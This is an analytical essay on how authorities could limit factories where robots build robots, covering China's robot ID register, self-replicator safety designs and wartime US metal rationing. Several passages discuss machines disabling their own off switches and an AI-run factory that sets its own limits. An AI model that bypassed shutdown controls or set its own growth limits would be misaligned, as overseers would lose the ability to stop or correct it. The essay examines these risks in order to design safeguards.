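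A shortage of reducers will not limit humanoid production for some time. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would raise the simple ceiling to one million humanoids and then two million. Humanoid production would reach that ceiling in about 2028 if it kept doubling every six months, but would still be below it in 2030 if it doubled every nine months. An authority that wanted to use reducers to limit production before then would have to ration them by law, for example by licensing each sale.

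Rationing would also become less effective once operators tried to get around it. Makers of reducers need no clean rooms and work to tolerances of micrometres, whereas chipmakers work to nanometres. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they expect production to reach that scale by the end of 2030. Rationing might not trigger a surge that large, but an operator with good machine tools and plenty of money could probably replace its supplier within a few years.

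Stockpiles would shorten the period further. An operator that had bought an extra 60,000 planetary reducers in advance could build 10,000 more robots after its supplier stopped shipping. To keep control for longer, an authority would have to limit new reducer factories as well as sales, and perhaps also the grinding machines those factories use. American or European officials could not ration reducers alone, because the established suppliers are Japanese and their fastest-growing rivals are Chinese.

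Reducers would probably be more useful for checking a ledger than for stopping a plant. Suppose a company reports making 10,000 robots, each with six planetary reducers, but its suppliers' records show that it bought 90,000 reducers. The company should be able to show that the other 30,000 are in storage or were used for repairs. If it cannot, it may have built another 5,000 robots. This check works even when reducers are plentiful, provided that the suppliers keep honest records and the company does not make its own reducers.

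### The identity code for humanoid robots

*Humanoid robots in China's Hubei to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reported in May that managers of a pilot in Hubei province wanted to trace faults and settle who was liable when a robot broke down. Later that month, a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a national platform for humanoids and a standard for managing them from manufacture to recycling.

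The standard gives each humanoid a 29-character code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that two characters identify the country, four the manufacturer and six the model, and that the last 17 are the robot's serial number. By June the platform covered more than 100 companies, 200 models and 28,000 robots. Chen and Liu cite an estimate that Chinese makers shipped about 14,400 humanoids in 2025, so the register already includes a large share of recent production.

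The standard also covers robots after they leave the factory. 周 (2026) reports in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* that every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry on the system. A repair firm needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. Before recycling a robot, the owner must erase its data and unlink it from all accounts and other systems.

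These rules are not yet law, although they use the word "must". The document is a group standard, which is a voluntary standard issued by industry bodies, and more than 30 leading companies have signed agreements to apply it. Guangming Daily reported in June that mandatory standards were being prepared. Companies also have some commercial reasons to take part voluntarily. A business director at one Hubei manufacturer told Chen and Liu that the scheme would lower maintenance costs and help the company sell more robots.

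Different people can see different amounts of the data. Anyone can scan a robot's code with a phone and read its maker, model and production date. The Hubei platform also holds repair records and can show joint wear, battery condition and accuracy in real time. Its managers say a second-hand buyer could use the code to check a robot's service history. Real-time data would be valuable to an inspector, because joint wear could show that a robot was working at night in a supposedly idle plant. But the managers described the data as a tool for repairs and accident claims, not for inspecting factories.

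### The draft rules of November 2026

In August the ministry published a draft guideline for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including common rules for identity codes, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In early November it released draft measures that would extend the codes from humanoids to all robots. Public comment ran until 5 December.

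The change of scope matters more for self-expanding production than anything in the original standard, because it would bring in industrial robot arms. The measures could also make the codes compulsory. *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the coding standard behind the measures is voluntary, but that such a standard becomes binding in practice when a government regulation refers to it.

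*工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 中财网, describes the proposed procedure. A manufacturer applies to the platform for codes and marks each robot with one before it leaves the factory, in digital, human-readable and scanner-readable forms. The manufacturer then has 20 working days to report which codes it has used. The platform cancels any code from the previous year that has not been reported by 31 January, which prevents companies from building up a reserve of unused codes.

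The draft would also limit the number of codes a manufacturer could apply for each year, generally to three times its actual output in the previous year. A manufacturer could get more by submitting evidence of its production, and a new manufacturer could apply based on its plant's design capacity. Since every robot would need a code, this is close to a capacity budget, although the ministry says the purpose is to prevent safety risks and tidy up production.

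The limit does little to restrain growth. A company that used its full allowance would triple its output every year, doubling it about every seven and a half months. By most estimates, fully automated industry would grow more slowly than that. A few companies could still reach the limit, since UBTECH's humanoid sales in the first half of 2026 were about 3.7 times those of a year earlier. An owner could also set up new companies, each with a starting allowance based on its design documents.

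But the ministry could turn the same procedure into a real ceiling by changing one number. If it set that number at 120 per cent of the previous year's output, a company could increase production by only 20 per cent a year unless officials approved more. China already limits steel and aluminium capacity, so a quota on robots would have a precedent there.

### How well the register would work as a ledger

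China's register is strongest on new production. The reporting deadline of 20 working days is short by official standards, and a plant that doubled every year would grow by only about 5 per cent in that time. The draft also partly covers the opening stock, because manufacturers would have to register the serial numbers of robots they had already sold.

The most serious gap concerns robots that never leave the plant. The draft requires a code before a robot leaves the factory, which makes sense for products sold to customers. But a self-expanding plant would keep many of its robots and use them to build the next batch. Its operator could argue that those robots needed no codes because they had not left the factory. The standard from May covers robots in use as well as robots for sale, but it is voluntary and applies only to humanoids. The final measures could close the gap by requiring a code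 when a robot passes its tests or starts work, whichever comes first.

Scrapping is another weak point, because erasing a robot's data and removing its links protects the last owner's privacy but does not prove that anyone destroyed the machine. An operator could report 500 robots as scrapped and keep using them. A company could also build a new robot around the code of an old one. The rule on replacing key parts offers some protection against this, since the repair firm needs permission and has to test the result. For a proper ledger, someone would also have to see the scrapped robots or collect a part they could not work without.

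Manufacturers supply the data themselves. Under the draft, they are responsible for its accuracy and must keep supporting documents, which would help an auditor. A factory visit would be of limited use, because a plant that makes a robot every ten minutes does not keep many on site. Liuzhou's automated warehouse holds 112, less than 19 hours of production. An auditor would have to trace the robots to their buyers or compare the codes with purchases of parts.

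Even an accurate count of humanoids would show little about how much work they could do if officials counted small models together with industrial machines. UBTECH reported selling 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for the whole world in 2025, but only 921 of them were full size.

The register also covers only part of what makes a factory grow. The 28,000 robots on it in June were fewer than the robot arms the world's factories make in three weeks. The November draft would add robot arms, but not machine tools, furnaces or buildings. In Binder's accounts, these make up far more of a fast-growing economy than robots do. An official who checked only the robot codes could miss a plant that was tripling its foundry. China's register is a promising list of robots, but an authority would need separate records of plants and machine tools to measure productive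 capacity.

### Calo's proposal for an American robotics commission

The United States has no comparable register. The best-known proposal for a national robotics body there, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014), would not have created a register. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wanted a small agency of engineers and lawyers that would fund research, advise other agencies and lawmakers, and bring companies and officials together. He thought giving it general enforcement powers so early would be "highly undesirable".

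Calo argued that a dedicated agency would bring together expertise on robots. When Toyota drivers complained that their cars had sped up on their own, the road-safety agency could not tell whether the software was at fault and had to ask NASA for help. Aviation, medical and financial regulators were dealing with similar machines separately and learning little from one another. Calo preferred a new agency to relying on existing bodies, such as the White House science office, because he thought scattered expertise would make less sense as robots became more important. The new agency could also become a regulator later.

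An authority over self-expanding production would need engineers who know how to make reducers, because it would have to judge whether a plant could now make its own. Clerks with scanners can count robots but can't make that judgment. China's draft does not address that question, since it gives a robot the same kind of code whether the robot greets shoppers or builds other robots.

Lawmakers would need the same advice to write a workable definition. Calo writes that Nevada's law on driverless cars, the first in America, defined an autonomous vehicle as any in which artificial intelligence took over from a human operator. That definition included ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, so the state had to repeal the law and start again. A law that covered every factory where robots help to make robots would also be too broad, because it would already apply to Liuzhou, where the robots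 mostly move boxes.

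## Safety rules proposed for self-replicating machines since 1980

Calo and the Chinese ministry were both considering robots built by people. Safety rules for machines that build more machines have come almost entirely from a small group of space engineers and nanotechnology researchers, who began working on the problem in 1980. Most of their rules are meant to stop machines from multiplying when nobody wants them to, but an authority trying to limit a robot plant would more often face an owner who wants the plant to grow.

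### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers at NASA's 1980 summer study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. In its first year, robots would pave a platform, start digging up the surrounding soil and put up a roof of solar cells. The factory could then enlarge itself, build copies for neighbouring sites or make goods for people. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would start out 120 metres across with a 1.7-megawatt power supply. If it doubled every year, after ten years it would weigh about 100,000 tons and use nearly 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

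The team assumed the one-year replication time, so that figure is weak evidence of how fast such a factory could grow. It chose the 100-ton seed partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much and partly because earlier studies and a former head of the agency had used similar figures. It chose one year for much the same reasons. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 proposal, starts with 10 tonnes and has the factory grow to 100 tonnes before it replicates.

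The NASA team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, whereas earlier studies had assumed 96 per cent at most. The engineers listed every chemical element the factory would need, then changed the design to avoid many of the exotic ones. They even included a chip plant that weighed 7 tons and drew about 20 kilowatts, which now looks very optimistic. Metzger and colleagues later left chips until last in their lunar plan. The NASA team did allow the factory to import information, so workers on Earth could operate it by remote control or supervise a computer that ran it.

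Besides the limit on generations, NASA's engineers proposed stopping the factories with a radio signal from Earth that could cut the main power line of one factory, a group or all of them. They expected this to be fairly easy because a factory distributes power from a central source, whereas an animal produces energy in every cell. They worried more about smaller replicators, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, because a large population of them might be almost impossible to control. The engineers suggested making these machines infertile when they became crowded, or building predator machines to take them apart.

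The engineers then asked how intelligent a machine would have to be to find and disable its own off switch. They concluded that it would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding itself. They did not establish whether these would be enough. A self-repairing factory would need some of these abilities anyway, and a machine that can replace a broken power switch can probably also bypass a working one. AI systems already write software, so a factory run by one would have the programming ability from the start.

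An off switch can also become useless because people depend on the machine. The NASA team asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, and thought it would be difficult or impossible. Officials would likewise hesitate to shut down plants that made much of a country's steel or housing, and would find it easier to stop a plant while it was still small.

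### Instructions and parts from outside

Designers can prevent a machine from copying itself by leaving out something it needs. In a "broadcast architecture", they leave out the instructions. A central computer sends each step to all the machines, which carry it out without storing the whole plan. If the computer stops transmitting, the copying stops. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to the machinery that makes proteins. In one experiment, researchers cut production of one protein by 98 per cent by blocking the messages for it.

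A machine that escaped from a broadcast system could not build anything by itself. But someone could record the instructions and replay them, or set up a second transmitter. The operator would also have a good reason to keep a copy of the instructions on site, since a broken radio link would otherwise halt production, but that copy would remove most of the protection. The machines must also stop when the signal does, instead of carrying on with their last order. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules for BattleBots, the televised fighting robots, which must shut off their motors and weapons within one second of losing contact.

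The "vitamin architecture" does the same with parts, materials or fuel. Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019) proposes supplying lunar machines with sodium and chlorine from Earth, because both are scarce on the Moon. Stopping the shipments would stop replication. As a further safeguard, the machines would depend on a central store of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium at the lunar south pole.

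Requiring a "vitamin", an input the machines can't make themselves, prevents them from replicating with local materials alone, but the right vitamin depends on where they are. On Earth, anyone can get sodium and chlorine from table salt, so a robot plant's vitamin would have to be something few firms can make, such as precision reducers. Like any imported critical part, it would become less effective as a control as the operator found substitutes. The NASA engineers were already removing vitamins when they changed their design to avoid exotic elements.

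Some designs use both methods. In "exponential assembly", tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling their number repeatedly until the surfaces are full. Freitas and Merkle consider this system very safe because the arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer. The limited space also provides a simple capacity budget.

### Factories instead of free-living machines

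In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) quotes a list of the abilities such a machine would need, compiled by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research and advocacy group. The machine would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and sunlight, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever it found and turn the result into more machines, all in one tiny package. The tiny fabricators inside a factory need only the last of these abilities and would be inert outside the factory.

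Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the center, proposed in 2003 that molecular manufacturing be confined to fairly large, self-contained "nanofactories", with a central authority controlling what the nanofactories could make. People could still invent new products, using design software that kept the results within safe limits. Of all the proposals from this period, theirs comes closest to an expansion permit, because the authority could refuse to let one nanofactory make another.

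In a 2004 paper that Freitas quotes at length, Phoenix and Drexler went further, arguing that nanotechnology could expand production exponentially without free-living replicators. The machines would not have to move around, feed on natural resources or mutate. This was significant because Drexler, who had done more than anyone to publicise self-replicating assemblers, now considered them unnecessary. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, but they expected weapons to be a greater problem because those would be easier to build and would attract more investment.

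Phoenix and Drexler's argument is convincing about grey goo, since an engineer who wants cheap products has no reason to build a machine that consumes forests. But it is not very reassuring about growth, because a fixed factory can make the equipment for a second factory, and the two can equip two more. Their proposal rules out machines that can escape but still allows exponential expansion, which they regarded as the main benefit.

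A manufacturer could instead sell factories that cannot reproduce because they lack a piece of software or one necessary process. The NASA team called these "mules", after the infertile animal. They predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would supply what was missing, and doubted that any government or company could stop replicating factories from spreading for long once they were on sale in any form.

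### Exact copies and limited generations

Copying errors matter because machines can pass them on. If an error causes one machine to spend all its time reproducing, its descendants inherit the fault and, as the NASA engineers pointed out, may soon outnumber the machines that still do their jobs.

An error in a self-replicating machine's blueprint might produce a slightly different machine that still works. Suitable encryption can prevent this, because an error in the stored blueprint turns the decoded version into nonsense and the faulty machine cannot reproduce. Error-correcting codes store extra digits that allow a machine to find and repair mistakes before it copies the blueprint. Both methods preserve the original design, but neither slows a design that already grows fast, and whoever holds the encryption key can still change the design.

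*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes limiting growth directly by restricting the number of generations. The mechanism is modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each machine would carry a row of blank memory cells and have to physically remove one before making a copy. Its offspring would inherit the shortened row, and when the cells ran out, the whole lineage would stop reproducing. Ellery prefers physical removal to a software counter because removal is more robust.

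If each machine makes r copies in every generation and then goes on to reproduce in the next, the population after i generations is:

P = (1 + r)^i

If each machine makes two copies per generation, 13 generations produce 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines. With one copy each, reaching a similar number takes 20 or 21 generations. Ellery considers one copy safer because making two requires a second counter, which could fail. If it failed and every machine made five copies per generation, 13 generations would produce 6^13, or about 13 billion machines. Ellery compares this failure to cancer. As a backup, Ellery proposes putting a computer virus in each machine that would wreck its neural networks if it started a third copy.

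Nobody has tested such a counter in a self-replicating machine. The closest practical experience is with genetically modified crops. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator" genes, intended to stop the crops from spreading their genes to nearby fields, had only limited success. Machines may be easier to control than plants because engineers can choose every part, but no test has shown this.

### The Foresight Guidelines

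In February 1999 about a dozen people met in Monterey, California, to draft rules for molecular nanotechnology, which would use molecule-sized machines to build things. They included Drexler, Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein, who edited many of the later versions. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, sponsored the workshop with a smaller research institute. Jacobstein recalls in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that the group was still debating whether to publish when the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. The essay made the public worry about self-replicating technology, and a version of the rules went online that June.

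Freitas and Merkle, who both worked on the final text, reproduce the main rules. The first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should limit proliferation, make every replicating system traceable, encrypt its instructions, and discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories. They should build in safety mechanisms, such as a need for artificial fuel or broadcast instructions, or a date on which the device stops working. Developers should share the manufacturing technology only with responsible groups that follow the guidelines, but anyone could have the finished products unless they threatened global security.

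The rule that "replication systems should generate audit trails" is especially relevant to self-expanding production. If every machine recorded each machine it made, those records would form a ledger for the plant, but the rule does not require anyone to audit it.

Compliance was voluntary. The drafters hoped to repeat the success of the American rules on recombinant DNA from the 1970s, under which privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review without being required to. Those researchers were already doing the experiments, but nobody in 1999 had a molecular replicator to submit. By 2006 Jacobstein had turned the guidelines into scorecards for researchers, companies and governments to rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He admitted that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made it difficult to get the guidelines accepted. He also wanted the rules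 to become specific enough to enforce by law, perhaps through laboratory certificates, random inspections, compulsory insurance and heavy penalties.

Early support came mostly from people close to the authors. Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle worked, was the first company to endorse the guidelines. According to the Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*, a General Dynamics team checked its design for a self-replicating system against the guidelines, with Freitas as a consultant. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious" but noted that developers could relax them later.

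The guidelines came closest to influencing the law in 2003, when Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill in the House of Representatives. The amended bill called for a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the use of encryption. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

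### The argument over a ban

Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies. Freitas replied that a ban would fail, and that it would mainly stop responsible groups from developing defences. Jacobstein similarly argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. Joy also objected to the proposed defences, which he called "outlandishly dangerous".

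Freitas and Merkle cite Reynolds's example that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and seventy years later German missiles were falling on London. This isn't very persuasive, because Germany had many other reasons to build missiles and Britain had many other reasons not to. A better argument against a ban is that research could move to secret government laboratories, where outsiders would have even less influence over safety.

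Freitas did support one narrow ban. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators", machines that could find their own materials and multiply in the wild. Governments would monitor other replicators and regulate them according to their danger, as they do with explosives. For example, anyone can buy a highway flare, but most American states let only licensed professionals use large fireworks. For accidents, he and Merkle imagined a range of emergency responses like those for fires, from a kitchen extinguisher to a fleet of aircraft.

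The case against a general ban is weaker for robot plants than for molecular machines. Jacobstein argues that controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because bomb materials are hard to get, whereas molecular factories could use ordinary carbon. Robot plants lie somewhere between the two. Steel is easy to buy, but a large plant also needs a site, a power connection and thousands of precision parts, all of which inspectors can look for. But Binder's worry about countries that refuse to hold back would remain.

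Freitas's classification also leaves a gap. A robot plant that buys its steel, draws power from the grid and stays on its own site does not forage in the wild, so his moratorium would not cover it even if it doubled every year. How strictly governments regulated it would then depend on whether they considered rapid growth dangerous in itself.

### An owner who wants growth

A plant where robots build more robots would satisfy most of the Foresight design rules if it operated indoors, used purchased parts, encrypted its software and kept a complete record of every machine. Its owner could still use every new robot to equip the next plant, because the rules set no maximum size.

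These safeguards give control to whoever holds the piece the machine lacks. This is usually the owner, who runs the transmitter, keeps the encryption key, buys the vitamins and sets the counter. With two copies per generation, an owner who added five memory cells to Ellery's counter would multiply the final population by 3^5, or 243. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. That adversary could be a company with good engineers and many orders to fill, as well as a terrorist.

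To restrain a machine's owner, someone else must control a part the machine needs. A regulator could, for instance, hold the digital keys that new robots need to start. If it approved 1,000 robots, it would release 1,000 keys, and the plant could not start more robots than its permit allowed. China's draft rules would require a code for every robot, but a robot would still work without one. A key system would work best while the plant bought its controllers from an outside firm that built in the lock, because a plant that made its own controllers could leave the lock out.

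The law could help by making a permit cover a machine's descendants, which would prevent an owner from treating a second plant as new and unregulated. The NASA team raised a related problem when it asked who would own the offspring if one country leased a replicating factory from another. The offspring might go to the parent's owner, or the user might keep them and pay royalties on what they made. The team expected such arrangements to become very complicated within a few generations.

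*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) proposes a factory run by people, because Shubov doubts that anyone can build a fully autonomous one soon. Astronauts would operate it, except on the Moon, where the operators would probably be workers at computers on Earth. The factory would need more operators as it grew, and it would make simple machines for itself but import most of the complicated ones. An authority on Earth could therefore limit its growth by withholding machinery or staff, although Shubov chose the design because it was easier to build, not for safety.

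In Shubov's third stage of colonisation, however, space colonies make almost all their machines from local materials and import only some high technology. Even before then, they could replace some imports with cruder equipment. One type of power station would need turbines from Earth, which weigh 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt. Stirling engines are much simpler to make and turn more of the heat into useful work, but they weigh 18 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. A colony that lost its supply of turbines could build the heavier engines and keep growing, though probably more slowly.

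Wei's *AI Autonomous Governance Factory*, a preprint from June 2026, takes the opposite approach and puts the controls inside the factory. One production line would make the factory's own equipment and try out new products, while another would handle mass production. Wei calls the result a closed loop of "equipment producing equipment". An AI system would run the whole factory without human intervention and govern its own objectives, rules, boundaries and risks. The preprint is a conceptual proposal by a single author and is not evidence that the arrangement would work.

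An AI that checked its own decisions might catch some faults sooner than a visiting inspector. But if it could also change the limits on its own growth, a regulator would have no independent way to enforce them. The AI would also direct the line that makes its equipment, which comes close to rebuilding itself, the last of the four abilities on the NASA list. A regulator should approve such a factory only if people outside it set the limits and control the power supply.

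## Budgeting steel, copper and aluminium in wartime America

During the Second World War, American officials limited what thousands of factories could produce by rationing the steel, copper and aluminium that nearly all of them used. The War Production Board (WPB), which President Roosevelt created in January 1942, ran the rationing. Both weapons makers and the builders of new weapons factories needed the three metals, so officials had to decide how much to use for weapons immediately and how much to use for expanding the capacity to make weapons later. The owner of a self-expanding plant similarly has to decide whether to sell a robot or keep it to build others.

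American munitions output grew from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $56.4 billion in 1943, both at 1943 costs, according to War Production Board figures reproduced in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). Output therefore doubled about every eight months, faster than most forecasts for automated industry. But according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, almost all war output came from growth in an economy with many idle workers and plants, and from a fall in civilian investment. Once that kind of slack is used up, it can't supply further growth.

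### Why priority ratings failed

The government first ranked orders by priority. Each military contract was rated A, B or C, with ten grades under each letter, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Officials soon gave almost everything the top grade so that nobody could blame them for delays, and contractors passed their ratings on to their suppliers. When A-1 became too common to distinguish urgent orders, officials split it into A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above it.

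Priority ratings set the order in which contractors got metal without limiting the total promised. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration, explains that officials allocated metal three months at a time, while ratings never expired. Contractors came to hold rights to more metal than existed, and a rating became little more than a "hunting license". In June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications for ratings reached Washington in a week. A regulator who gave favoured robot plants priority for chips without fixing the total would probably have the same problem.

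That month the WPB ordered some 30,000 metalworking plants to join its Production Requirements Plan. Each plant had to report its products, orders, stocks and needs, and officials in Washington would decide how much of each metal it could buy. The plan let officials avoid sending steel to a plant that lacked the copper to go with it, and the reports uncovered large surplus stocks.

But makers of parts seldom knew which finished product their parts would go into, and critics pointed out that a plant could close because someone had lost its paperwork. The WPB also had too few staff to judge so many plants and too little time to hire more. By November, Time magazine reported that red tape had stifled the plan.

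### The feasibility dispute

In early 1942 the armed services ordered more than the country could make, so no system of rationing could have met the demand. In the first half of the year they and other agencies placed contracts worth over $100 billion, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year.

The WPB's Planning Committee, led by the economist Robert Nathan, had warned of this in March. Its memorandum appears in the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). Agencies wanted $62.6 billion of munitions and construction in 1942 and $110 billion in 1943, but the committee thought $40 billion and $60 billion were feasible. It predicted that pursuing the higher targets would produce new plants with no materials, half-finished goods and idle factories. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War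 II* (2001) says Nathan and his colleague Simon Kuznets based their challenge on estimates of national output and the labour force.

In September Kuznets calculated that the goals for 1943, plus what was left unfinished from 1942, came to about $97 billion, at least a quarter too much. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply service, was furious. HistoryNet describes a two-week dispute, after which the military conceded that its goals should not far exceed industry's maximum output.

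The economists' estimates were good enough to use. Industry made about 10 per cent more in 1942 than they had thought possible, whereas the agencies had asked for over 50 per cent more. But the economists' warnings did not bring quick cuts. The Army's supply programme for 1942 stood at $62 billion in February and was not cut to $31 billion until 12 November, according to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Bureau of the Budget's history. By then the year had seven weeks left, and the new figure was roughly what the Army was going to receive anyway.

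### New factories against weapons

Agencies wanted $62.6 billion for 1942, including $14.9 billion for factories and other construction. The Planning Committee suggested cutting construction by 45 per cent and munitions by 28 per cent, without touching aircraft or merchant ships. It admitted that it could not defend the individual figures, which it offered mainly to start negotiations.

Building a factory uses steel that could have gone into weapons, and the factory makes up for this later only if it gets workers and materials. *Defensive War* concludes that the United States built many factories it could neither use nor supply. Locomotive works switched to making tanks even though the railways needed locomotives more than the army needed tanks.

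In April 1942 the WPB issued Order L-41, which prohibited factory expansion without its approval. This was an expansion permit, but the WPB automatically approved projects that the armed services requested. It also set up a committee to cancel plants that could not start production by the middle of 1943, though the official history calls the committee "rather ineffective". The cutoff made sense for a government that needed weapons by a certain date, but the owner of a self-expanding plant has no such date and may always prefer more growth to more sales.

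Builders started far fewer projects after the middle of 1942, and construction slowed about six months later. By then they had finished most of the aircraft, steel, aluminium and ammunition plants. *Defensive War* attributes the slowdown more to shortages, persuasion and argument than to formal controls. Construction slowed about nine months after the Planning Committee's first warning, long enough for a plant that doubled every year to grow by nearly 70 per cent.

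The later metal budget treated construction more sensibly, making builders compete openly with the Army and Navy for the same steel. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) lists fourteen agencies that claimed metal that year, including the WPB's own Facilities Bureau and the official in charge of synthetic rubber. An authority over robot plants would similarly need a single budget for robots and buildings, because an operator with separate limits could shift materials from one to the other.

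### How an allotment reached the mill

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the WPB in September 1942, presented the Controlled Materials Plan that November. It took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. Under the plan, the WPB set a budget for each government agency and left the agencies and their contractors to divide it up.

An agency first worked out how much metal it needed. In the *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), the War Production Board told contractors to prepare a bill of materials for each product, giving the weight of every metal in it, including scrap. The bill listed the inputs to one product, much as an input-output table lists the inputs to each industry in an economy. It also gave the lead time, the number of months between the mill's delivery and the finished product, so that officials knew when the metal had to arrive. An agency that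 wanted 50 ships, each needing 2,000 tons of steel, would ask for 100,000 tons.

The WPB's Requirements Committee then compared all the requests with the supply. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, and the estimated supply was 15.4 million. The committee allotted 16.7 million tons, or 85 per cent of the request. If the shipbuilding agency received the same share, it would get 85,000 tons. It could then build 42 ships, postpone eight and keep 1,000 tons in reserve.

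Next, the agency divided its steel among its main contractors. A shipyard with ten ships to build would receive 20,000 tons and an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket for a particular programme and month. The yard might order 18,000 tons and pass 2,000 to a firm that made hatches. That firm might order 1,800 tons and pass 200 to a forge that made the hinges. All three had to quote the number when ordering from a mill, and their combined orders could not exceed 20,000 tons.

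Mills reported their shipments to the WPB, which could check them against the allotments. Cheating was punishable by a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Firms whose products went to many different buyers got their metal directly from the WPB, because nobody could trace a ticket through so many buyers.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider the plan a retreat from detailed planning because the WPB no longer tried to judge every plant. Their figures for the last quarter of 1943 show how the requests shrank at each stage, with steel in millions of short tons and the other metals in millions of pounds.

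| Metal | Requested by agencies | Estimated supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper alloys | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The committee promised about 9 per cent more carbon steel than it expected the mills to make, possibly to keep them working at full capacity. This caused little trouble because agencies did not pass on their full allotments, and contractors apparently did not order all they were allowed. The WPB was overbooking, as airlines do. An authority that wanted a firm ceiling on growth could not safely do the same.

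### Hoarding, false figures and results

Officials who reviewed the services' programmes before the plan took effect found supply officers rushing to finish goods that would have sat in storage for two years. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. The plan may have encouraged hoarding at first, since firms had eight months' notice that strict rationing was coming. Stocks at the merchant shipyards fell to their lowest level in August 1943, just after the plan became compulsory, then rose again. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the drop may simply have come from the push for maximum production.

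At least one government office, which distributed aluminium shapes to aircraft makers from Dayton, Ohio, deliberately overstated its needs to get a larger allotment. When it received less than it had asked for, it did not cut its production plans, as the rules required. Its stated needs and its production did not match until two quarters later. Auditors could have caught the overstatement sooner by multiplying the aluminium in each aircraft by the number of aircraft delivered and comparing the result with the office's requests.

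Early historians gave the plan enormous credit. Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that it had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", pointing out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Using monthly figures, Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Their statistical tests showed most kinds of production speeding up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowing from late 1943, with no acceleration that the plan could explain. They credit high profits and wages instead, and compare the mobilisation to a gold rush.

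Their case about output is convincing, but an authority that wanted to limit growth would judge the plan by whether firms stayed within their allotments. There is little evidence on this because the plan was never severely tested. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, both because orders were falling. Metal was becoming plentiful, so firms had little reason to cheat to get more.

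The WPB also wanted the mills to produce as much as they could. An authority over robot plants might have to hold purchases well below what suppliers could make, which would leave suppliers with unsold goods and a strong temptation to sell them secretly.

### Parts that were scarcer than metal

By early 1943 many programmes were short of parts rather than metal. A shipyard could have all the steel it needed for the quarter and still lack valves or motors. The old priority ratings, not the Controlled Materials Plan, still determined who got these parts. The Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited. Time's *Business Struggle for Power* describes a fight over parts among the rubber, escort-ship and aviation-fuel programmes, in which the rubber programme got 43.6 per cent of what it wanted.

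The WPB responded in February 1943 with an order that set stricter rules for scarcer parts. Makers of the least scarce parts only had to report their output and orders. For more critical parts, the WPB had to approve the delivery schedule. Buyers of the scarcest parts needed permission before ordering, and officials could choose which factory would make them. Officials could also move orders from overloaded factories to ones with spare capacity.

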